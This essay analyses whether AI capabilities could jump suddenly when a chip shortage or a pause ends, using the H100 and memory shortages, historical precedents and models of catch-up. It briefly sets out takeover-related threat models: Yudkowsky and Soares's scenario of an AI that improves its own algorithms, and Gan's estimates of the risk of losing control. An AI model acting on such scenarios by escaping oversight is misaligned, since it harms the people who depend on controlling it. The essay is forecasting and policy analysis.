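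The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, shows how much the size of a jump depends on the assumed trend. The ship was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But warships, which Grace used for comparison, had been growing along a curve that kept getting steeper. If all ships were following that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

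People disagree about how often such jumps happen. Participants in a debate about AI kept citing a probability of about 5% for a big discontinuity, and one critic replied with a list of 50 technologies, of which 12, or 24%, had plausibly had one. A defender of the lower figure accepted that 24% was reasonable for a jump at some point in a technology's history, but said the 5% was for a jump around the time AI reaches human level, a much shorter period. The defender also expected fewer surprises in a field where many people are already working hard. The critic's list relied on quick judgments, and one entry was probably wrong. It attributed Gutenberg's press to a "hardware overhang" from Chinese printing, but another participant pointed out that European printers almost certainly developed their methods independently.

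Neither count gives a usable probability for AI in a particular year. Grace was looking for jumps, and ten jumps in 37 trends means little unless we know how many years of each trend the search covered. A five-month jump after a chip shortage would also be far too small to appear in Grace's study. Ten years of progress at the current pace would be 140 ECI points, while the gain from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, the record holder in Epoch AI's September data, is 36 points.

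### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for making advanced AI safe. The plan relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, research effort and data. They explicitly do not assume the same about calendar time. If AI systems took over AI research, capabilities might rise sharply within months, but the assumption would still hold because research effort would have risen sharply too.

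If a developer's compute suddenly rises tenfold when a hardware shortage ends, a roughly continuous relationship between compute and capability is a reason to expect capability to jump over a short time, not an argument against it.

Shah and colleagues consider sudden improvements manageable under their plan if they are rare, if they stay within a narrow area, and if no model goes straight from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably.

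They give several reasons to expect sudden jumps to be rare. Large jumps have been rare in other technologies, for which they cite AI Impacts. In a field as crowded as AI, many teams work on separate problems, so a breakthrough on one problem tends to leave the others as bottlenecks. Results on broad sets of tasks have also been fairly predictable. In one study, researchers used small models to predict the average error across 17 tasks for a model trained with 20 times as much compute, and were within one percentage point. Another study gives weaker support, with errors of up to 20 points when extrapolating over a tenfold increase.

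Narrow abilities are more erratic, but part of the suddenness comes from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and every token must be right. If a model gets each token right 80% of the time, it will get the whole answer right about 11% of the time. At 95% per token, this rises to 60%, so a gradual improvement in the underlying skill produces a jump in the score. Shah and colleagues concede that the jump still matters, since users often need the whole answer to be right.

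The objection they take most seriously is that AI might cross a threshold, such as a level of coherent reasoning that unlocks many abilities at once. For example, asking a model to reason step by step helps only above a certain size. They reply that this is simply the size at which step-by-step reasoning overtakes direct answers, and that results with step-by-step reasoning improve smoothly as models grow. They add that other technologies also have thresholds but rarely improve in sudden jumps.

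This answer works when developers can switch methods as soon as the new one is better. Progress then speeds up at the switch but doesn't leap. Planes caused a leap in 1919 because their limited range had kept them from crossing the Atlantic until they were already much faster than ships. A hardware shortage could similarly hold back an AI method that works only at a very large scale until it is far ahead of existing methods. Thresholds also seem to matter more in Grace's study than Shah and colleagues suggest, since Grace connects them with at least three of the ten largest events: the 1919 flight, nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles.

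Reasoning models are a difficult case for the view that AI progress is continuous, because they brought a jump on several measures at once. Defenders of that view can reply that developers were also using more compute for reinforcement learning and inference. They may well be right, but research effort has no agreed unit, and it is easy to attribute almost any burst of progress to more of it afterwards.

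OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a better test of whether jumps stay narrow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as a significant jump in cyber capabilities. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. On a general index from Artificial Analysis (2026), however, it only matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The jump was therefore fairly narrow, and it started from an already high score. Shah and colleagues also expect that when one ability spikes, weaknesses elsewhere will probably limit the harm. But a narrow jump can still be worrying, since OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own risk framework.

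The evidence for continuity is weakest when compute rises abruptly. Shah and colleagues searched the literature and found only a few cases of a model going from chance to above 90% on a task. The two they describe are GPT-3 on math word problems and GPT-4 on a test of judging decisions without being misled by their outcomes. Both jumps followed a roughly tenfold or larger increase in training compute. Such increases from one model to the next have been rare, but a developer that suddenly obtained a much larger cluster could make one.

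## How chip shortages build up and end

One developer can suddenly increase its compute by opening a very large cluster. For the whole industry to do so, a shortage would have to leave a lot of unused potential and then end quickly. These are the first two premises of the argument for a jump. The shortage of Nvidia H100s from 2022 to 2024 is the best test of both, because it is over and there are decent estimates of how many chips the industry sold during and after it.

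### The scarcest input sets the total

Every unit of working compute needs some chips, some memory and some power. In the simplest model the proportions are fixed, so total output is the smallest of the amounts that each input allows:

output = min(chips, memory, power)

Suppose there are enough chips for 100 units of compute, enough memory for 110 and enough power for 130. Chips limit output to 100. If chipmakers double their production, output rises only to 110, where memory becomes the limit. If memory makers then double theirs too, output rises to 130, where power becomes the limit, so doubling both chips and memory increases output by only 30%.

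The end of a shortage can still cause a big increase in output if the other inputs have plenty of slack. If a company has chips for 100 units but memory and power for 250, doubling its chips would double its output. But slack is expensive, so the company has little reason to pay for that much memory and power unless it expects the chips soon.

The slowest-growing input becomes the bottleneck only once its slack is gone, so slow growth alone doesn't show that an input is the bottleneck now. A Stanford course page on AI compute names energy as the current bottleneck, apparently because it grows the slowest, at 15% a year, compared with 28% for memory bandwidth and 45% for chip production. If the three inputs in the example grow at those rates, chips limit output for the first nine months, memory for the next nine or ten, and power after that. Output grows at 45% a year, then 28%, then 15%,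 with no jump when the bottleneck changes.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is an example of one input becoming available quickly while another was still scarce. In the last quarter of 2024, roughly 38% of the world's supply went to buyers other than the four largest US chip designers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, probably because Chinese companies were stockpiling it ahead of new US export controls. The controls then closed the Chinese market, and the four designers' share jumped within a quarter. But packaging was still the bottleneck in early 2025, so the extra memory alone couldn't have produced a matching increase in their chip output.

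In practice, the proportions aren't completely fixed. A designer can put less memory on each chip, and a provider can serve smaller models, so easing a shortage probably helps somewhat more than the model implies. However, designers have been putting more memory on each chip. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the earlier H200.

The formula also describes new production, whereas developers train models on all the chips they have accumulated. A sudden change in production changes how fast that total grows. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and factories add 1.5 million a month. If production doubled overnight, the total after a month would be only 7% higher than without the doubling.

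### The H100 shortage

Nvidia released the H100 in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and GPT-4 the following March, and demand for chips to train and run such models rose sharply. TSMC could make enough logic chips for the H100 but couldn't package enough of them using chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), its method of joining logic to memory. In September 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, blamed "the shortage of our CoWoS capacity," as Shilov reported in *TSMC* (2023). Demand for CoWoS had suddenly tripled, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023).

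Other companies, such as ASE and Amkor, offered similar packaging but had less reason to expand. Expanding takes a lot of capital, and a ruined advanced package wastes several chips, together worth hundreds or thousands of dollars, rather than the one chip in a conventional package.

Liu said that TSMC was meeting about 80% of its customers' needs. If so, ending the packaging shortage instantly would have raised output by only about a quarter. The wait for H100 servers suggested a far larger shortage. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3* cites an estimate from the research firm Omdia that these servers took 36 to 52 weeks to arrive in late 2023. Both figures could be right, because TSMC's customers are chip designers such as Nvidia, which may have ordered what it thought TSMC could deliver instead of everything its own customers wanted.

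Nobody outside Nvidia knew how large the demand for H100s was. One writer's guess, which VentureBeat reported in 2023, was about 432,000 H100s, worth $15 billion. That included "maybe 25k" for Meta, but Omdia later estimated that Meta had bought as many as 150,000.

The biggest buyers did best at getting GPUs. Omdia also estimated up to 150,000 H100s for Microsoft, and about 50,000 each for Google, Amazon, Oracle and the Chinese company Tencent. Dell, Lenovo and HPE, which sell servers to other businesses, couldn't get enough GPUs to fill their orders. By February 2024, allocation had become so sensitive that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors, "We allocate fairly." Huang needed customers to believe this because, as Robison (2024) explains in *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*, those who expect to lose out may order more than they need.

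Padding of this kind makes a shortage look bigger than it is, because of how waiting times work:

waiting time ≈ unfilled orders ÷ monthly deliveries

If customers have a million chips on order and Nvidia delivers 100,000 a month, a new customer waits ten months. If a third of those orders are for chips the customers don't need, and they cancel them, the wait drops below seven months even though Nvidia delivers chips no faster.

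Waits for Nvidia's H100 fell quickly. The bank UBS estimated in February 2024 that they had gone from between 8 and 11 months to 3 or 4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs ease to three to four months*. By April, Dell's general manager in Taiwan put the wait at 8 to 12 weeks. Some companies had begun reselling H100s, partly because idle ones cost so much to maintain, and Amazon had made it easier to rent GPUs for short periods. But TrendForce reported in *NVIDIA's H100 AI Chip No Longer Out of Reach* (2024) that overall demand still exceeded supply and prices had not dropped much.

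Extra production explains only part of the drop in wait times. Epoch AI's figures imply that packaging capacity grew by about a quarter in the first two months of 2024, which would cut a ten-month wait to eight. Most of the rest must have come from a shorter queue, either because Nvidia was filling old orders faster than new ones arrived or because customers cancelled orders they had placed as a precaution.

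The shortage also lasted longest for the companies that matter most to the frontier. Klotz wrote in *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop* that the only customers still struggling in April 2024 were large developers of language models, such as OpenAI, which wanted tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Packaging remained scarce well after most buyers could get an H100 within three months. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest chip designers were still taking nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity in late 2024 and early 2025. Liu's September 2023 prediction that relief would take a year and a half was about right.

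Once TSMC had packaged the chips, they took months to reach users. SemiAnalysis traced the path of H100s in 2023 and found that Nvidia could ship finished circuit boards to server makers in July, four or five months after production began. The server makers then had to build the machines and often help install them on another continent. CoreWeave, a cloud company, couldn't start renting them out until November. Not all buyers have data centers ready, so chips from the same month come into use at different times. This spreads out a surge in production, whereas a uniform delay would only postpone it.

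The H100 shortage only partly supports the first premise. There was real unmet demand, but some of the backlog came from buyers ordering more than they needed, and the developers with the most ambitious plans were the last to get what they wanted.

### Supply grew fastest while chips were scarce

Chips were scarce in 2023 because demand grew even faster than supply. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold that year. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Supply therefore grew fastest when the shortage was at its worst, and more slowly once waits for chips had come down.

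These figures count chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides each chip type's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number sold. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way, and it counts chips when they are delivered, even if they are not yet in use. The data cover only Nvidia in 2022 and add Google from 2023, so the sixfold figure is less certain than the later one. But the difference between 6 and 2.5 is large, and the estimates for Nvidia, which led the surge, are the most reliable.

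Packaging, the actual bottleneck, also expanded gradually. TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers (the silicon discs that carry many chips) a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Capacity grew about 2.6-fold in the first year, or 8% a month, and 1.9-fold in the second. That is very fast for heavy industry, but the bottleneck did not disappear in any single month.

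So the second premise fails in this case for the industry as a whole. The closest thing to a sudden release was the surge of 2023, when Nvidia was selling its new chip in volume, but this surge came in the middle of the shortage.

### Whether capability followed

Capability growth did speed up soon afterward. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had been rising by about 8 points a year and began rising by about 15. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024. (Separate lines fitted to later data rise by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models.) Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40%, but in October 2024. The two measures cover many of the same models, so the six-month gap suggests that neither date is precise.

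These scores could be read as a rebound, with a flat year followed by a catch-up. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023. Thirteen months later, when many buyers had spent most of a year waiting for H100s, the best model was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that scored 127.3. At 8 points a year, the record should have reached about 134. Then the chips arrived, and by December 2024 OpenAI's o1 had scored 142, slightly above the trend line from GPT-4.

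This explanation has some weaknesses. GPT-4 scored 7 points higher than any earlier model, so part of the flat year may just be other developers catching up with an unusually good model. Its score is also very uncertain, with a range from 115 to 133. More importantly, a rebound should end when developers have made up the lost time, but the ECI was still rising by about 14 points a year in September 2026.

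A lasting change in the pace of AI progress would require permanently faster growth in compute, which the chip supply doesn't show. After 2023, the growth of new capacity fell back to 2.5-fold a year, close to the older rate. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. The leading developers' compute grew faster than the world's, with OpenAI's growing around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. But the compute used for the largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year for some time, so it's hard to find a new and lasting acceleration there.

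Larger pretraining runs on the new chips can't have started the acceleration, because it was under way before they finished. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on trends in training compute, estimates that OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, while OpenAI and xAI pretrained GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 in 2024 on about 100,000 H100s each. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 appear in Epoch AI's data in February and April 2025, about a year after the acceleration began, with scores of 137 and 139, below the 142 that o1 had already reached.

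Reasoning models are a better explanation. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, each time using only earlier data, and checked how well each curve predicted later data. On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well. "Reasoning" is also partly a label for several changes within a few months, including more reinforcement learning and more inference compute per answer.

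The exception was WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not been using reinforcement learning to train models for conditions like that. If a larger supply of chips had made models better across the board, WeirdML scores should also have started rising faster. Uneven progress would be expected if the cause was reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. This is only weak evidence, because the WeirdML record is short.

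Reasoning models don't explain all of the acceleration. The first, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated start. In between, Google and Anthropic released non-reasoning models that beat the GPT-4 family, and by October Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 134, 7 points above the April record. Such scores are uncertain by about 5 points either way, so the gain could be a real early acceleration or mostly noise.

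The chips probably mattered in a less direct way. Reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt an enormous number of problems, and a reasoning model uses far more tokens per answer than its predecessors. Developers would have struggled to do either at scale with 2022 hardware. On this view, the chip surge made the new method practical, but the method determined when capability improved and how fast. A similar surge without a new method that needed the chips might have raised capability much less.

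### From packaging to memory

As TSMC expanded its packaging lines during 2025, the four large designers' share of that capacity fell to between 80% and 85%, and memory became the bottleneck. By the second half of the year, the four designers were buying nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the world. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of their spending on chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Their spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and about two thirds of the increase went on HBM.

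Some customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and lithography machines at SK Hynix, the South Korean memory maker. A Micron executive called the shortage the biggest mismatch between supply and demand in 25 years in the business. According to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026), Micron had already sold all the HBM it could make through the end of 2026, and companies renting cloud capacity could expect longer waits.

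Advanced logic chips look like the next bottleneck. New AI chips such as Nvidia's Rubin use TSMC's 3-nanometer process, so AI will need a growing share of the most advanced logic production, and AI chip designers will have less room to gain more capacity by outbidding phone makers. Even if the memory shortage ended tomorrow, the supply of logic chips would limit how much the industry gained.

The capacity to serve tokens has grown more slowly than demand, but faster than one would expect from chip sales alone. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

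The shortage is less clear when we compare the amounts of supply and demand instead of their growth rates. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6. It estimated potential demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. By these estimates, the chips could more than meet demand for short requests, but demand could exceed supply for very long ones, such as those from coding agents working through large programs. Frontier models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, which makes the shortage worse for the companies whose models are most in demand.

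### Sudden or gradual endings

More compute takes longer to get the more of it a developer wants. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long developers would have to wait at each level of spending:

| What the developer has to do | Spending on compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | about $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
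| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip plant | about $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip plant | about $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year of delay. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI estimates 2035 after including the extra delays. A determined developer can beat these times, as xAI did when it built its first large cluster in Memphis in 122 days, but no one has built a chip plant that fast.

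Spending more money doesn't shorten the wait by much. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that the largest cloud companies' capital spending was around $600 billion, but that only part of it was for compute that would come online that year. Much of the rest was preparation for later. Projects will finish at different times, and a new chip plant starts with a high defect rate that falls over months or years. This suggests that shortages end gradually.

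One thing that could make a chip shortage end more abruptly is a lack of buildings or power, because finished chips can then pile up. Satya Nadella of Microsoft warned in October 2025 that a company might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", a remark that Tunguz, an investor, collected with similar ones. Suppose the world's computing capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year, and every company has to leave the latest three months' worth of chips in a warehouse. If they all plugged them in on the same day, working compute would jump by about 26%, but this would only make up for the three months of missed growth and return the total to its trend.

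Better software can raise capacity faster than new factories can. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, so the system reads the large model's weights from memory once for several tokens instead of once for each. This raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 on the same chips. Most providers probably use it already, but a comparable new technique would ease the memory shortage across the industry within weeks, and developers could then move some inference chips to training.

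Demand can also fall much faster than supply can rise. If investors lost confidence or customers cancelled padded orders, the shortage could turn into a glut in a single quarter, as partly happened with H100s in early 2024. Long lead times make this more likely, since companies that commission plants during a shortage are committed to capacity that opens years later, even if demand has fallen by then. Prices would drop suddenly, but the number of chips would not rise. A developer that still had money could rent the chips others gave up, although a slump severe enough to free a large share of the world's chips would probably also hurt that developer's fundraising.

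New generations of chips are the most plausible source of another surge in supply. The H100 led the 2023 surge. Epoch AI sees signs that growth slowed further in 2026. This might be chance, or a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not appeared in the company's reported sales by July. Google's TPUs have already provided a smaller example. Broadcom, which supplies them, roughly doubled its shipments of TPU computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, whereas ordinary growth would have added about 26% in three months. It sold 65% more chips, and the average chip was faster.

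The third-quarter shipment was about 2 million H100-equivalents. That is small compared with the roughly 20 million the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025, but probably more than Anthropic's entire stock in early 2026.

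## Whether progress catches up after an interruption

If AI developers stopped work on better models for two years and then resumed, they might quickly reach the level they would have reached anyway, or they might continue from where they stopped, two years behind. Only the first outcome would produce a sudden jump in capability. Much of the argument over pausing AI depends on which outcome is more likely, and the same question arises after a long hardware shortage.

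### A two-year halt in numbers

The best models have recently been gaining about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If the record stands at 170 when a two-year halt begins, it could then develop in several ways:

| Years since the halt began | No halt | Full catch-up within a year | Half catch-up within a year | Resumption at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
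| 2 | 198 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| 3 | 212 | 212 | 198 | 184 |
| 4 | 226 | 226 | 212 | 198 |

With full catch-up, the record rises 42 points in a single year, three times the usual pace. In general:

pace during catch-up = ordinary pace × (halt + catch-up time) ÷ catch-up time

To catch up in six months instead of a year, developers would have to move at five times the usual pace. With resumption, progress continues at the usual pace after the restart, and the models stay 28 points behind permanently.

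Even full catch-up does not take the models above the old trend line. A forecaster who had extended that line through the halt would not be surprised by a score of 212. But it would certainly be a jump for a safety team whose tests and safeguards suited a model at 170, because the team would have one year to prepare for three years' worth of progress.

How much of the lost progress developers could recover depends on which inputs kept growing during the halt. Over two ordinary years, the compute used for the largest training runs grows about 25-fold. If better algorithms contribute a further factor of three each year, or nine over two years, effective compute grows 225-fold. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, a developer who emerges from a two-year halt with all of the extra hardware but no new algorithms recovers about 60% of the lost progress. However, most of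 the 25-fold growth comes from higher spending. If budgets also froze and chips still became cheaper, the developer could afford only about 1.7 times as much compute as before, which would recover about 10%.

### Small training runs before large ones

Zach Stein-Perlman's 2023 essay for AI Impacts suggests two thought experiments for choosing between the two models. One is to estimate how much weaker the result would have been if someone had done a training run as large as GPT-4's in 2018. The other is to estimate how much weaker a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would be today than in a few years. If the differences are large, spare hardware can't make up for the time lost in an interruption.

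Stein-Perlman doubts full catch-up mainly because developers learn from each large run how to do a larger one. But this might only slow catch-up. In normal times, a developer whose training runs grow fivefold a year spends part of that year waiting for hardware. After a two-year halt, it might already have the hardware for a run 25 times as large as its last. It could first do a run five times as large, learn what went wrong, and then do the full-sized one. If each run took three months, catching up would take six months plus however long the developer needed between runs, which is much less than two years.

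Other losses would be harder to make up. Stein-Perlman lists several ways AI progress leads to more progress: AI tools speed up research, better models bring in revenue and investors, exciting work attracts researchers, and users generate data. A halt interrupts all of these. Frightening capabilities could also provoke opposition that slows development, but Stein-Perlman thinks the feedback speeds up progress on balance.

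Stein-Perlman is skeptical that researchers would spend a halt inventing better algorithms, because people who are good at scaling up training can't necessarily switch to that work, and a company that could easily have made faster algorithmic progress would probably have done so already. Some algorithmic improvements also appear, or become worthwhile, only in large training runs.

A chip shortage does less of this damage than a complete halt because developers keep training models, hiring people and serving customers, only with less compute than they would like. They also lose less progress, and should be able to recover it more easily.

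The essay also has a footnote about what happens when a developer suddenly gets much more money for compute. At one extreme, the money turns efficiently into compute, and capability depends on compute alone. At the other, extra spending is almost worthless for runs much larger than any before. Stein-Perlman expects the truth to lie between the two.

### Heninger's search for precedents

Stein-Perlman doubted that there was a great historical analogue. Later in 2023, Heninger looked for one in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, also written for AI Impacts.

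Heninger looked at several hundred graphs from two collections of data. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's average cost and the quantity produced. AI Impacts' own investigation of sudden jumps supplied 21 case studies, mostly of record performance.

To count, a graph had to show a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. The pause had to have a cause outside the technology, such as a war or a law, and the rapid growth had to come from an input that had improved during the pause. Heninger also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later completely legalized.

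The closest match was the land speed record, the fastest that any vehicle has traveled on land over a kilometer or a mile. The record stopped rising in 1939, as the Second World War turned industry to other work. It rose again in 1947, but significant progress didn't resume until 1963. Jet engines had appeared by then, but they went to military aircraft first, and private buyers couldn't easily get them until after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose extremely fast for two years before stalling again just short of the old trend line.

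This looks more like a shortage than a ban, because fast cars were legal but private buyers couldn't get the best engines. Once they could, performance jumped, which offers some support for expecting a jump when hardware becomes available. But about five years passed between the 707's entry into service and the first jet-powered record. Heninger also notes that the record had little economic or military importance, and that the most expensive cars built to break it cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. With more at stake, someone might have built a jet car sooner, and progress might have been smoother.

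Several other candidates failed one of the tests:

- **Optical fiber** had the right shape, with a pause followed by a return to the trend. But the cause was technical. Most new generations of the technology needed one major change, while the step from the third to the fourth needed three changes at once, so it took longer and brought a larger gain.
- **Particle accelerators** also went through slow and fast periods. Progress slowed as engineers exhausted one design and sped up when they found another.
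- **Prohibition**, the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, ended completely, and general industrial methods had improved in the meantime. Heninger couldn't find comparable prices from before and after. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.
- **Nuclear power** was getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s, until tighter safety rules made reactors far more expensive. Its advocates say looser rules could cut costs tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. Extending the old trend to the present would predict a millionfold cut, and nobody expects that.

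Heninger concluded that catch-up growth is at least uncommon after an externally imposed pause, and that if a ban ended at all, AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate.

That is reasonable evidence against treating catch-up as the default, but it is weaker than the figure of several hundred graphs suggests. Its strength depends on how many technologies stopped for an outside reason, started again without restrictions, and had an important input that kept improving. Heninger doesn't give that number, and it may be very small. If only three or four cases qualified, one partial match would hardly show that catch-up is rare.

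### Why good examples might be scarce

Heninger offers three possible explanations, which matter because they don't apply equally to every kind of interruption.

Governments rarely remove restrictions completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Researchers resumed work after a conference at Asilomar in 1975, but under strict guidelines. Some of these have since become looser, but the rules are still tighter than before the halt. A chip shortage differs because it can end without anyone repealing a rule.

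A ban can also destroy enthusiasm for a technology, leading investors to move their money elsewhere, students to choose other careers, and experienced people to leave. Capital may return quickly once the ban ends, but talent takes longer. A shortage is more likely to increase enthusiasm, because unfilled orders and high prices show that customers want more.

The last explanation is that a ban reduces demand for the input. Racing cars used so few jet engines that a halt in record attempts made no difference to engine makers. AI developers matter much more to chipmakers. A complete ban on AI would leave the makers of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory with few customers, though makers of advanced logic would suffer less.

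Most proposed pauses wouldn't stop all use of AI. If a government banned only larger training runs, companies could keep buying chips to run existing models, and suppliers would keep improving the chips. When the ban ended, developers could move some of those chips to training. Such a ban could therefore leave more hardware available than a pause that stopped all use of AI.

These explanations give little reason to rule out progress catching up after a chip shortage. The main reason to doubt it is that new chips arrive over months or years, as the H100 did.

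### Warships and reactors

Readers of Heninger's study proposed other precedents. One suggested the Washington Naval Treaty, under which the great powers limited their fleets between the world wars. They built few new warships while aircraft kept improving, and after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the United States built carriers rapidly. The reader counted a small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one and found that the American carrier fleet grew about eightfold by 1945.

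Heninger found data on total naval tonnage that seemed to show a rebound for the US Navy, perhaps one for the Italian navy, and none for the other great powers. A writer on naval history then persuaded Heninger that the figures were unreliable, because they mixed warships with support vessels and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places.

Even with perfect data, the example would be weak. The United States built so many ships because it was at war, and it would have built many even without an earlier treaty. The number of ships also measures production, so it is more like the number of copies of an AI model that a company can run than the ability of its best model.

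Nuclear power is a disputed case. Another reader considered it a good example of stored potential, because engineers had designed several generations of better reactors that utilities mostly never built. On this view, looser rules would bring slow growth at first, while the industry trained workers and rebuilt its factories, and faster growth later. The industry would recover only part of what it had lost, and the cost of materials would always limit how far the price could fall.

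The reader's forecast fits neither simple model, since progress would start below its old rate and only later exceed it. The forecast is about something that hasn't happened, but the pattern seems plausible for AI after a ban long enough for experienced teams to break up, and less so after a shortage, which would leave those teams intact.

One reader suggested looking at patents. When an important patent expires, an expensive input can quickly become cheap, and researchers could check whether products that depend on it suddenly improve. A patent expiry would be more like the end of a hardware shortage than most of the cases Heninger considered.

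### The argument against pausing

In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the idea of an overhang to argue for developing powerful AI quickly. Much like Shulman and Sandberg, he reasoned that powerful AI would bring gradual change if it arrived while hardware was scarce, whereas waiting would let spare hardware pile up.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect intelligence to have thresholds. An AI that needs a large share of the world's computers might be just clever enough to invent much more efficient algorithms and chips, after which the same hardware could run a thousand better systems. They think there is plenty of room for efficiency gains, since a modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city,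 while a person runs on about as much power as a large light bulb. They add that when a large training run ends, its chips would be free to run many copies of the AI at once.

They also deny that gradual progress would solve the underlying problem. Nobody knows how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want, and they think people don't learn how by releasing smarter systems as early as possible.

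Yudkowsky and Soares call Altman's argument a hollow excuse because he went on to build far more computing hardware. His motives don't affect whether the argument is right, but the buildout does show that it rests on a weak assumption. Moving early limits spare hardware only if the world's stock of chips would have grown about as fast otherwise. In fact, companies have built so many AI chips in large part because AI products succeeded, so racing ahead used up existing hardware but also funded much more.

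An overhang can still be harmful once the hardware exists. A government that capped training compute today would do so after the boom, when a huge stock of chips already exists. A cap would cause a jump only if developers could escape it suddenly. Stein-Perlman describes several ways this could happen: the rule could expire, a court could strike it down, or a rival country's success could frighten the government into repealing it.

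How a government lifts a cap may matter more than how long the cap lasts. Suppose it freezes the size of the largest permitted training run for two years, while developers could otherwise have increased it fivefold a year. If the government then removes the cap, the next run could be 25 times as large. If it instead lets the cap rise tenfold a year, developers gain on their unrestricted path by a factor of two each year and take between four and five years to reach it. Stein-Perlman recommends either raising the cap gradually or replacing it with safety audits of large runs.

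### Compute growth during a pause

The economist Li Gan models a halt after which progress partly catches up, rather than catching up fully or simply resuming. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The developer's compute doubles every six months, even during a pause. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a year of compute growth doubles how fast a model of any given ability does research.

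For a 12-month pause at the beginning of this period, Gan's equations reduce to a simple rule, with all times in months:

2^(arrival with pause ÷ 12) = 2^(arrival without pause ÷ 12) + 1

The first improvements arrive almost 12 months late. But the final milestone comes at about month 23 instead of month 18, so the developer has made up nearly seven of the 12 lost months. If the same pause began at month 12, the final milestone would come about nine months late, because the developer would have less of the path left to make up time on.

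In this model, the early pause lowers the probability of losing control of AI by almost five percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because progress is faster afterward and the developer spends less time at each dangerous level of ability. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the probability. Both results assume that the danger of advancing rises in proportion to speed. If moving twice as fast were more than twice as dangerous, even an early pause could increase the risk.

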